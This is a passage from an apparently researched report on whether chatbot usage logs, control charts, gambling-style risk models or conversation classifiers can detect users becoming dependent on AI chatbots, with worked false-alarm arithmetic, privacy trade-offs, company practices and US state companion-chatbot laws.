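Outages are imperfect experiments in other ways. A student who catches up on homework the day after an outage will use the assistant more that day, even if their habits are stable. Other users will have switched to a rival product. A permanent change, such as the loss of a companion feature that left users grieving, is even less suitable because it alters the conditions the user has to return to.

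A company could also count how often each person tries to reconnect while the service is down. This may be the closest sign of withdrawal in a log, although someone with a deadline will also keep trying.

Planned breaks would give cleaner results. Volunteers could agree to go without the chatbot on one randomly chosen day each month, giving twelve known disturbances a year. They would need to be able to end a break at any time, since some people turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

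### What existing records lack

To test the signals, researchers need to recognise the same person over time, follow them for long enough to fill several windows, and question them repeatedly about dependence. The main records each lack at least one of these:

| Record | People | Length of history | Repeated questionnaires on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, a public collection of conversations | 2.6 million internet addresses | A single conversation for about 95% of them | None |
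| Bing Copilot logs (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 11,905 | Up to 6 months | None |
| ChatGPT and Gemini panel (Wang and colleagues) | 2,626 | 4 months | None |
| Donated ChatGPT histories (Karnam and colleagues) | 300 | 714 days on average | None |
| ChatGPT experiment (Fang and colleagues) | 981 | 28 days | Weekly |

WildChat is the largest and the least useful for this purpose. It identifies people by scrambled internet addresses, but several people can share an address and one person can have many. Only 837 of its 2.6 million "users" had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. The 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* (2025) come from links that people chose to make public, so they aren't a record of anyone's ordinary use.

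Companies can follow people much better because they have account logins. Hicke and Tomlinson used this advantage to show that Copilot users as a group moved toward more complex tasks during 2024, although individuals changed very little. Most of the shift came from new users whose habits differed from those of earlier users. Average emotional use across a platform could rise for the same reason, even if no individual's use changed.

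Records of conversations with companion chatbots are scarcer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 remained after the researchers removed role-play and very short conversations. It also includes 110 people who talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, which is too few sessions to estimate autocorrelation in any individual.

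OpenAI is probably closest to having what a test needs, because it holds long user histories and has already taken part in research with questionnaires. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* combines an analysis of real ChatGPT use with a 28-day trial. The analysis identified a small group of heavy users whose conversations often contained emotional cues. Asking a sample of these users and a sample of lighter users the same questions every few weeks for a year would fill the largest gap in the table.

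### Consent and privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so researchers have good reason to be careful with full histories. Wang and colleagues worked on restricted systems with de-identified conversations from people who had opted in and were paid. Karnam and colleagues relied on the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Participants requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them for $5, plus $2 for a survey. The researchers did not collect the file of profile details, but they note that the conversations could still reveal who someone is.

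Donated histories also have a scientific advantage. People may behave differently if they know that researchers will read their conversations, and donors didn't know this when they wrote theirs. But researchers can't go back and ask how dependent a donor felt at the time. They can ask if they follow people forward, though participants will then know they are being observed. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking participants to donate their past history when they join, then comparing their use before and after that date.

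Some privacy measures would make a test impossible. The study of 36 undergraduates kept no link between a history and the student who supplied it. This protects the students, but it means that researchers could never send them a follow-up questionnaire. If a separate organisation held the list matching names to codes, researchers could connect logs with questionnaires without knowing whose they were.

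Software on the user's phone or the company's servers could reduce each day to a few numbers, such as minutes of use and the share of emotional conversations, and send only those, so the researchers would not need to read any messages. Even these numbers are sensitive, since session times can show when someone sleeps. Adding random noise would protect users more but would also obscure the fluctuations that the signals depend on.

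Publishing the results is easier, because sensitivity and specificity require only the number of people with and without an alarm, counted separately for those who shifted and those who did not. Small groups could still be a problem, since Hicke and Tomlinson reported figures only for groups of more than 200 users, and even a large study might have fewer than 50 people with a correct alarm.

### Deciding the rules in advance

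The review *Early warning signals and critical transitions in psychopathology* (2021) recommends that researchers define a relevant shift before they begin, pilot demanding designs, and choose variables that are meaningful for participants. Defining the shift is the hardest part for chatbot dependence, because the young adults whom Milton and colleagues surveyed could call themselves dependent and still score low on the existing scales.

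The shift could reasonably be defined as a large rise on a scale of problematic use that lasts at least four weeks and comes with evidence of harm to sleep, work or relationships. Everyone would have to start below the threshold. The user's own judgement could be a second outcome, reported separately. A few questions every week would help date the shift. The study should also record whether the log series itself jumped, so that the signal and the shift can come from the same variable.

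The researchers would also have to fix the window, the method of removing trends, the alarm threshold and the expected direction of change. *Efficacy of early warning signals and spectral periodicity for predicting transitions* shows why direction matters. It examined movement data from eight people with bipolar disorder. In seven, at least one of three indicators changed significantly in the four weeks before an episode. But autocorrelation changed in the expected direction in only one person and in the opposite direction in four. Anyone who accepted a change in either direction would have counted all five as successes.

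Choosing the settings and testing them on the same people causes a similar problem. The phone study of psychiatric patients detected about 40% of the 40 relapses at a 5% false-positive rate, but the researchers had chosen the model's settings using those same relapses. They say the method needs testing on other patients. A chatbot study could set aside half its participants from the start and use their data only for the final test.

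Researchers should then score alarms as predictions of later shifts. In their simulations, Ashwin and colleagues use only the data available at a chosen moment to predict whether a system will tip within a fixed period. They score these predictions on systems that tip and systems that don't. In a chatbot study, the software could predict every Monday whether a shift would begin in the next eight weeks. An alarm would be correct only if a shift began in that period, and an alarm after the shift had begun would not count.

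The software would have to make these predictions for every participant, including the great majority who never become dependent. Comparing its predictions with those from a simple cutoff on hours of use, applied to the same people, would show whether the signals added useful information.

Participants should not see the alarms during the test. Saqr and colleagues warn that students might change their behaviour if they or their teachers could see a warning, and chatbot users might do the same. A user who cut down after seeing an alarm would look like a false positive. The researchers would still need a plan to help anyone whose questionnaire answers suggested serious trouble, even without an alarm.

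The number of shifts determines how large the study must be. If the true sensitivity is 40%, its standard error with n observed shifts is √(0.4 × 0.6/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so estimating sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 shifts. If 3% of users shifted in a year, the researchers would have to follow about 3,100 people for a year, and if 1% did, about 9,200. Nobody knows the rate, so a pilot study should estimate it first.

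Dropout and the detector's start-up period would both increase these numbers. About a quarter of the participants whom Suh and colleagues tried to survey again after a year did not return. At that rate, a study that needed 3,100 people at the end would have to recruit about 4,000. A detector that compares two 50-day windows also can't raise an alarm in its first 100 days, so it would miss every shift in that period. Donated histories would solve this for anyone who already used the chatbot regularly.

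Specificity would be much easier to estimate. With about 3,000 people who did not shift, a specificity of 75% would have a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points.

### The example of WARN-D

The depression project WARN-D shows that a study of this size is feasible. Its protocol, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, describes a plan to follow 2,000 students in the Netherlands for two years, excluding anyone who already had at least moderate depression. Participants would wear a smartwatch and answer questions four times a day for the first three months, then complete a survey every three months. They could earn up to €90 in total.

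The team has finished collecting the data. In January 2026 it opened a competition to predict who would become depressed, using data from around 1,750 young adults (Universiteit Leiden, *Machine-learning competition on forecasting depression in young adults*, 2026). The results do not appear to be public yet, and the team has not reported how well early-warning signals performed. CORDIS's *Using Network Theory to Predict Depression Onset*, an official account of progress up to September 2025, describes a doctoral project that is testing both established signals and new ones designed for psychology.

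WARN-D may be a better test of general risk factors than of slowing down. A student who became depressed in month 14 would have stopped rating their mood 11 months earlier, and the surveys would date the onset only to within three months. A chatbot log would have the advantage of continuing through the weeks just before a shift.

Leenaerts reports in *A contestant's view on the WARN-D machine learning competition* that the organisers made an avoidable mistake. They at first filled in missing outcomes with zeros, which trained models to treat people who skipped a survey as if they had not become depressed. About 27% of the outcomes in the training data were missing, so the error was sizeable, and the organisers later released a corrected version. The same mistake could be worse in a chatbot study, since the heaviest users of Character.AI were less likely to answer a second survey.

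Leenaerts also worries that the test group of 466 people is too small to identify the best model, because when many models are compared, one can come out ahead by chance. A chatbot study with 92 shifts would have the same problem if it compared dozens of detectors, so the researchers would do better to choose one or two before seeing the results.

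## Do simpler warning methods work better?

Early-warning signals measure how quickly someone returns to their usual level after a disturbance. Checking whether that level has moved is easier. A company can also compare a user with people who later got into trouble, or use software to read what the user writes. None of these three alternatives requires a tipping point.

### Control charts

A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement leaves the range of the same person's earlier baseline. Engineers developed the method to monitor production, and psychologists now use it on daily ratings of mood. The usual version has four steps:

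1. Record a baseline, such as 28 days, and calculate its mean m and standard deviation s.
2. On each later day, update a running average A by giving the new value y a small weight w, so that today's A = w·y + (1 − w) × yesterday's A. With w = 0.1, today's value counts for 10%, yesterday's for 9%, and older values for less and less.
3. Set an upper limit at m + L·s·√(w/(2 − w)), where a larger L makes alarms rarer.
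4. Raise an alarm when A exceeds the limit.

Suppose someone uses a chatbot for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If w is 0.1 and L is 2.56, the limit is 35.9 minutes. If their use rises to 40 minutes and stays there, the running average crosses the limit after about nine days. A single 90-minute evening would also raise it above the limit, to 36 minutes, so analysts often cap extreme values. With a cap at three standard deviations above the mean, that evening counts as 60 minutes and raises the average only to 33.

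The chart can also catch slow drift, which the moving-window procedure subtracts. If this person's nightly chat gets one minute longer every week, the alarm comes after about seven weeks.

*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) tested a control chart on 41 people in remission from depression who were coming off antidepressants. The participants rated their feelings five times a day for four months, which produced 21,180 observations. The chart tracked the daily average of one item, "I feel restless". The idea of tracking restlessness came from a pilot study of seven patients, in which the two who relapsed had both noticed it beforehand. Smit and Snippe published their analysis plan in advance and tested the idea on new people.

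Restlessness crossed the limit, triggering an alarm, in 15 of the 22 people whose symptoms returned (68%) and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26%). An alarm was about 2.6 times as likely in people who had a recurrence as in those who stayed well. Symptoms returned in 75% of the 20 people with an alarm and in a third of those without one, compared with 54% of the whole group.

In 10 of the 15 correct cases, the alarm came at least a month before the recurrence, which would give a doctor time to act. But some of these early alarms were probably luck. If people who later had a recurrence also had chance alarms at a rate of 26%, about six of the 22 would have had one, and a chance alarm early in the study would look like a long warning.

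The study of critical slowing down by Smit, Helmich and colleagues appears to draw on the same tapering project, so the two methods are unusually easy to compare. The control chart caught many more recurrences than autocorrelation in the early version of that study, but it also raised more false alarms. An autocorrelation alarm was 1.7 to 7.6 times as likely before a recurrence as when none followed, depending on the settings, so each alarm may have been as informative as one from the chart. The chart still looks like the better choice for a screening tool that should miss few people.

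The method's success depends on which feeling it tracks. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* applies the method to the man who rated his mood for 239 days. His restlessness crossed its limit on day 51, well before his relapse around day 127. His ratings of feeling "down" crossed their limit briefly around days 92 and 126, but did not stay mostly above it until day 139, when he was already ill. However, day 51 was only nine days into his taper, so the falling dose may have caused the restlessness.

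Nobody knows what the equivalent of restlessness would be for a chatbot user. Researchers could look for it as the pilot study did, by asking people who have become dependent what changed first. The first change might be late-night use, or turning to the chatbot before calling a friend.

The baseline can also be unrepresentative. Smit and Snippe's participants were already tapering during the baseline period, so some may have been growing restless before the monitoring began, which would make a further rise harder to detect. Restlessness also fell significantly in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well, perhaps because people tend to report more bad feelings at the start of a study. A new chatbot user's first month may be just as unrepresentative. If they use the product heavily because it is new to them, the limit will be too high to catch a later rise.

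The formula for the limit also assumes that each day's value is unrelated to the previous day's. If daily autocorrelation is 0.5, the running average fluctuates about 1.6 times as widely as the formula predicts, and false alarms become much more common. Chatbot logs would probably need wider limits.

### Allowing for weekends and bad days

Someone might use a chatbot for 60 minutes on workdays and 10 minutes on weekend days. If they start spending 30 minutes with it every Saturday, an ordinary control chart will show Saturday as a quiet day, because 30 minutes is below their overall average of 46.

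*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) compares each day only with similar days. Its more successful method keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for workdays and weekends, with and without an unpleasant event. It converts each new value into the number of standard deviations above the mean for that kind of day, then calculates the running average as before.

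In simulations of daily mood, this adjustment gave correct alarms up to 16 days earlier on average, and the first false alarm came no sooner than with the ordinary chart. The gain was largest when events and weekends strongly affected mood and the change due to depression was small. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some days, false alarms came sooner. On the record of the man who came off antidepressants, the adjustment made little difference for most of 12 negative feelings. The adjusted chart did detect a rise in suspicion 25 days earlier and a rise in loneliness that the ordinary chart missed, although both warnings were brief.

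The simulations used a baseline of 300 days. In a 28-day baseline with a bad event every fifth day, only one or two weekend days would include such an event, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation. A chatbot company could still adjust for weekends, since it knows the date of every session. But it would rarely know about a quarrel or a failed exam, and guessing when such events happened could make the chart worse.

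### What gambling companies look for

Online gambling offers the closest established example of using behaviour logs to flag a loss of control. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* finds that researchers can identify a small group of high-risk gamblers from their account data. Useful clues include deposit patterns, the hours at which people gamble, the range of games they play, and whether they cancel withdrawals to keep gambling with the money, as well as the time and money they spend.

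*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used data from several operators and countries to predict voluntary self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask to be shut out of their own accounts. Those most likely to self-exclude made frequent deposits within a session, used several payment methods, played several types of game, and often used tools such as spending limits. The paper reports "reasonable prediction performance" for models trained in some countries and used in others. The models probably transferred well because these behaviours do not depend on how much people stake, which varies by country.

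Such models can give a warning early in someone's gambling. *Online Problem Gambling* describes a study in which Braverman and Shaffer grouped 530 sports bettors by how often, how heavily and how erratically they bet in their first month. In the high-risk group, 70% later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. That figure is a positive predictive value, and it is hard to judge without knowing what share of the other bettors did the same. *Integration of artificial intelligence-based solutions into electronic gaming machines for responsible gambling* cites a model that identified self-excluders 35% more accurately, but a relative improvement doesn't show how many it still misses.

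A more serious problem is that the outcomes these models predict, self-exclusion and account closure, don't always indicate problem gambling. Some people with a gambling problem never exclude themselves, and some people close an account because they are bored. Frequent use of spending limits may also show that a gambler already knows about the problem, in which case the model has detected it rather than predicted it. A better test compares account data with a questionnaire. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) did this for 1,287 players at a European online casino. According to the review, only a few studies have confirmed that their high-risk groups score in the problematic range on such a questionnaire.

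A chatbot company could look for similar behaviour, such as deleting the app and reinstalling it within days, or repeatedly paying to get past a message limit. But it would lack the financial records that make gambling accounts so informative, and it would need thousands of users with known outcomes to train a model. Letting users lock themselves out would help people who want to stop and give researchers an outcome to predict, though that outcome would have the same flaws as it does in gambling.

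### Software that reads the conversations

Conversation classifiers use a language model to answer a fixed question about a chat, such as whether the user expresses affection for the assistant. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 of them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem issues, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 check for narrower cues, such as pet names, and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. The paper also introduces a larger second set, but most of its analysis uses these 25.

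The researchers checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples. In a sample of about 400 users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the classifiers work. If a single message is enough to flag a whole chat, long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged.

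The same project followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Among those with enough days of data, the share of conversations that triggered a given classifier stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. One might expect dependence to develop in this small group, but the researchers did not establish whether it did. They also could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused the rise.

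OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a later system that distinguishes healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment that harms relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. Clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases when judging ChatGPT's replies, but they did not judge whether users were dependent. The emotional reliance test that OpenAI introduced at the same time also scores replies. As of an August 2026 update, OpenAI still used its mental health evaluations to measure how its models perform. These tests can show whether a model encourages dependence, but they can't identify which users are becoming dependent.

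Anthropic's classifiers describe the user in more detail. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), they rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" for attachment and, separately, for reliance and dependency. Mild reliance means habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI, but the person still functions normally. Moderate reliance involves distress when the AI is unavailable, and severe reliance means the person cannot function without it. According to The Decoder, the classifiers found severe attachment in roughly 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, in a sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

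To validate the ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared them with 350 labels that one person gave to 50 conversations. The main model matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

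The classifiers also identified a group of conversations that session times could not reveal, in which users described the AI as their only or main emotional outlet. About half of these users called this a problem while continuing to do it, which comes close to the definition of problematic use. But each rating covers a single conversation, so the study could not show how anyone had reached that point.

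Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested detectors for 14 behaviours in conversations with companion chatbots, such as claiming an exclusive bond or deferring to the AI about one's feelings. The data came from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Twelve detectors met the researchers' standard in at least one version. The other two were meant to detect compulsively returning to the chatbot, which occurred only once in the data, and saying that one no longer needed to talk to other people, which occurred five times. Both detectors would be especially useful for identifying dependence. The tests also used one positive example for every four negatives. Positives are much rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in practice.

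At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 11%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to recurring patterns rather than single remarks. This is sensible, but their data can hardly show whether such patterns come before harm, because the median chat history covered about two and a half hours among the 63 participants with usable timestamps. Nguyen and colleagues also count dependency as one of the harms, so the behaviours and the harms partly overlap by definition.

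Anthropic also uses classifiers for other questions. One checks live Claude conversations for risk of suicide or self-harm. In a study of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, the company identified people seeking personal guidance, which many people do without being dependent.

All these classifiers recognise signs of dependence once a user has put them into words, but nobody has shown that they can predict it. Researchers could start by following users at the mild level of Anthropic's scale to see who moves up. They could also use a control chart to track how often each user's conversations show mild reliance. There is already some evidence that questionnaires can help with prediction. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, motives for using AI predicted problematic use a year later.

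### How the methods compare

| Method | How early | Accuracy so far | Kind of dependence | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning signals | In theory, before average use changes | Preceded about a third of recurrences in people tapering antidepressants | Problematic use, emotional dependence | Months of frequent measurements per person |
| Control chart | Once the level starts to move | 68% sensitivity and 74% specificity for recurrence of depression (Smit and Snippe) | Any kind with a suitable daily measure | About a month of baseline, then daily values |
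| Gambling-style model | Possibly after a month of use | 70% of one high-risk group later left (Braverman and Shaffer) | Problematic use | Thousands of users with known outcomes |
| Conversation classifier | Usually once the user expresses dependence | 74% exact agreement with a human label (Sharma and colleagues) | Mainly emotional dependence | The text of conversations |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. Only the first two rows include a test of whether an alarm came before a change in the same person, and that change was a return of depression. Control charts have the best evidence relative to the data they need, and a company could start using them without first collecting thousands of known cases of dependence.

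Skill loss would be hard to catch with any of these methods. A control chart could track scores on a monthly test taken without AI, but with the settings above, it would take about nine months to detect a drop of one standard deviation. Overreliance is slightly easier to catch, because a classifier can flag when a user repeatedly asks what to do and accepts every answer.

### What slowing down could add

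If early-warning signals worked, they could flag a user before their average use changed. How far in advance would depend on the kind of tipping point the user was approaching.

In the fold model, a simple control chart may give an earlier warning than autocorrelation. The model's resting level, √μ, is always half the recovery rate, so the two fall together. In the earlier 400-day example, the resting level drops from 0.5 to 0.25 by day 300. If the daily fluctuations start with a standard deviation of 0.1, a control chart of the level would raise an alarm around day 140, even with limits widened to allow for autocorrelation. By then autocorrelation would have risen only from 0.37 to 0.45, too little to detect in one person's record.

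The signals are more useful when stability falls but the resting level stays the same. In Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, for example, a skilled person delegates nothing until the AI overtakes them, but takes longer and longer to recover from a brief spell of delegating. Average delegation would give little warning of the collapse.

Even then, a control chart might give some warning. If someone's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per day and the shocks stay the same, their average use doesn't change, but each temporary rise tends to be larger and last longer. With the widened limits, the running average would exceed its upper limit on about 8% of days, up from 0.5%.

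The chart could not show what had triggered the alarm. Someone whose use has settled at a higher level might benefit from a daily limit, while someone who takes longer to calm down after each bad week may need more support during those weeks. Autocorrelation could help distinguish these two cases if the record was long enough to measure it.

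## How many false alarms would a platform-wide detector raise, and what would they cost?

A warning method that does fairly well in a clinic can be nearly useless on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, because the base rate, the share of users who have the problem it is meant to detect, is very low. Even a small error rate among everyone else then produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

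### How common is dependence?

The most useful estimate is still OpenAI's from October 2025, that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened attachment. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeated this one in February.

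Estimates of emotional use are much higher. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a survey in which 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship, and an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a leaked figure for chats seeking life advice, nearly half of which are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. But people can seek company or advice without becoming dependent, so none of these numbers is a base rate for dependence.

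The 0.15% is also a rough estimate. OpenAI has to accept some false positives to find enough of the rare cases, and it warns that its estimates may change substantially. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, and the company had not corrected for this, two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. But the software also misses people who are attached to ChatGPT and never write anything that shows it.

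### One round of alarms

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 75%, roughly what autocorrelation achieved in some of the depression studies. Nobody has measured either rate in chatbot users. Among a million users, 1,500 show signs of attachment, and the detector flags 600 of them. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 998,500, or about 249,600 people. About one in 417 of its alarms is correct.

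The table shows how this changes with a better detector or a higher base rate. Sensitivity is 40% throughout.

| Share of users affected | Specificity | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 75% | 600 | 249,625 | 0.24% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 600 | 9,985 | 5.7% |
| 5% | 75% | 20,000 | 237,500 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 99% | 20,000 | 9,500 | 68% |

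An alarm multiplies the odds that a user is affected by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For the first detector, this ratio is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, so an alarm raises the probability from 0.15% to only 0.24%. In the group where 5% are affected, the same detector raises it from 5% to 7.8%. An alarm is much more likely to be correct in that group, mostly because more of its users are affected to begin with.

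A base rate of 5% is plausible for companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues found dependency that they judged harmful in 6 of 114 donated conversations (5.3%) with Replika and Character.AI characters. However, people who donate their conversations may not be typical. A company that monitored only its companion users would also miss anyone attached to an ordinary assistant.

A specificity of 99% is hard to reach. The time-varying models in the depression studies came close but missed nearly all of the shifts. A detector with a sensitivity of 6% and a specificity of 95% would raise 90 correct alarms and about 49,900 false ones per million users. Its positive predictive value would be 0.18%, lower than that of the first detector in the table. Smit and Snippe's restlessness chart would reach 0.39%.

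Software that reads conversations has the same problem. Suppose a classifier finds every message in which a user says that only the AI can meet their needs, but also wrongly flags 2% of other messages. In a test with one positive example for every four negatives, the ratio Nguyen and colleagues used, 93% of its alarms would be correct. But in their full set of conversations, only 16 of 12,726 user messages contained such a claim. The classifier would raise about 254 false alarms, and only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

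These estimates still overstate how well an early-warning signal would perform, because OpenAI's figure counts people who already show signs. A warning should reach people before that, so the relevant number is how many users are about to develop signs. Nobody knows how long the signs last, but if they last ten weeks on average and the total is steady, about 150 people per million develop them each week, or 1,200 in eight weeks. If they last a year, about 230 people per million develop them in eight weeks. The first detector would then flag about 92 of those 230 people and raise some 250,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,700 would be correct.

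### Checking every week

False alarms add up when a live detector checks people every week, as it would in monitoring for depression. If the false-alarm rate is 1% a week and the weeks are independent, an unaffected user has a 59% chance (0.99^52) of getting through a year without an alarm. The other 41% of unaffected users would get at least one. To keep that yearly figure to 1%, the weekly rate would have to be about 0.02%.

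The weeks would not really be independent. Someone with irregular work might trigger the detector every month while another user never does, so fewer than 41% of users would be affected. There would still be about 520,000 false alarms a year per million users, but they would be concentrated on fewer people, and the same translator might receive dozens.

Requiring alarms in two consecutive weeks would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of unaffected users only if errors were independent. A 50-day window that moves forward by a week keeps 43 of its 50 days, so whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause another.

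A second check helps more if it uses different information, such as a short questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire identifies 80% of affected people and correctly clears 95% of the rest, regardless of what triggered the alarm. After the detector with 99% specificity, it would leave 480 correct alarms and about 500 false ones per million users, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. After the detector with 75% specificity, it would leave about 12,500 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of all remaining alarms would be correct. These figures also assume that flagged users complete the questionnaire honestly.

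### What a false alarm costs

The first detector raises 416 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on its alarms makes sense only if the benefit of one correct alarm outweighs the harm of 416 false ones, which depends on what the company does after an alarm.

A break reminder might take five seconds to dismiss, so the 416 false reminders for each correct one would take about 35 minutes in all. That is little time to lose if the correct one helps somebody stop for the night. But the company hardly needs a detector for such a minor interruption. It could show the reminder to a quarter of its users at random and reach 375 of the 1,500 affected people, compared with 600 using the detector, or show it to everyone and reach all 1,500. Monitoring a million people to reach another 225 with a pop-up seems hard to justify, especially if users learn to click past pop-ups.

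A false alarm also does fairly little harm if it only changes how the chatbot replies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when someone keeps deferring to the AI about their feelings, the chatbot could ask for their own judgement before giving advice. But even gentle responses can hurt. In one conversation they studied, a chatbot urged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

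If a company used the first detector to restrict access, it would lock out about 249,600 unaffected people to reach 600 affected ones. Even with 99% specificity, it would lock out about 17 unaffected people for every affected one. Some of the people locked out would lose something they value. In a 2026 survey by the *Washington Post* and Elon University, reported in Korean by Kim (2026), 27% of respondents asked chatbots personal, emotional or social questions, and half of those said talking to one made them feel better when stressed or upset.

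Correct alarms could also do harm, because the people most attached to a chatbot would suffer most from losing it. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight" when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. A user in Nguyen and colleagues' study felt guilty about not spending enough time with her companion, but also told it that it had helped keep her alive. A sudden lockout could be dangerous for someone like her, so a company that wanted her to use it less would do better to reduce her use gradually and with her agreement.

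Alerting someone else can do irreversible harm. A parent who receives a mistaken warning may read a teenager's private conversations, and a later apology can't restore that privacy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. The error rate supports their argument, because when 99.8% of alarms are wrong, a message to a parent is almost certain to be about a child who showed no signs.

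Users don't notice when a company records a risk score, but the score can last much longer than a pop-up. It can follow someone for years and influence decisions its designers never intended it for. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could keep such signals as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. If a company needs a score at all, it could delete the score after a few weeks and let the user see and dispute it.

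### Costs without an alarm

A detector would also intrude on the privacy of people it never flags. The company has to monitor a million people to find 600, and if the detector reads messages, that includes their confessions and arguments. Early-warning signals can be less intrusive because they can be computed from session times alone. Session times are sensitive too, but most people would probably rather share those than their conversations.

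Missed cases can also do harm. The first detector would fail to flag 900 of the 1,500 affected users. About 0.12% of the people without an alarm would be affected, compared with 0.15% of all users, so a user could learn almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. If the app displayed a message like "your use looks healthy", those 900 people would have a reason to ignore a worried friend. Parents could also overlook signs of a problem if they assumed the company would alert them. A company can avoid most of this harm by never presenting the absence of an alarm as good news.

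The company running the detector would have a commercial interest in how it is used. Participants in a workshop run by Cheong and colleagues pointed out that businesses provide almost all AI companions and want to keep users pleased. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that, in OpenAI's joint research with MIT, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst outcomes on average. A company that acted on correct alarms would therefore often be discouraging its heaviest users. It could avoid this by setting the threshold so high that the detector rarely raised an alarm, and say it did so to limit false alarms. It could also use the scores to find people who would struggle to cancel a subscription. Outside auditors would need to see how many affected users each threshold misses, as well as how many false alarms it prevents.

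### What companies do now

OpenAI mostly relies on responses that do little harm when a user doesn't need them. It has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, sends some sensitive conversations to safer models, and trains its models to encourage contact with other people. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5's score on the company's emotional reliance test rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October. Better replies reach every user, whether or not a detector has flagged them, but a good score on difficult test conversations doesn't show that fewer people become dependent.

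OpenAI has also begun tracking risk across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time. In internal tests spanning several conversations, these changes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without, which suggests that an unneeded note does little harm if it affects only the chatbot's replies.

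The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence. This makes some sense, because a single conversation about suicide can justify an immediate response, while dependence may become clear only over weeks, and there is usually time to ask the person about it.

### What the laws require

American states have moved quickly on companion chatbots, which are systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship. By June 2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with laws on them. All of these laws require operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and MultiState lists the intervals for eleven states:

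| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No three-hour rule | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that California and Oregon require a prompt to take a break as well as a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, while Washington's hourly reminder for minors doesn't include a break prompt. Some laws also restrict the chatbot's behaviour. Oregon's, for example, bars companion chatbots from simulating emotional dependence on a user whom the operator knows or has reason to believe is a minor (Mayer Brown, 2026).

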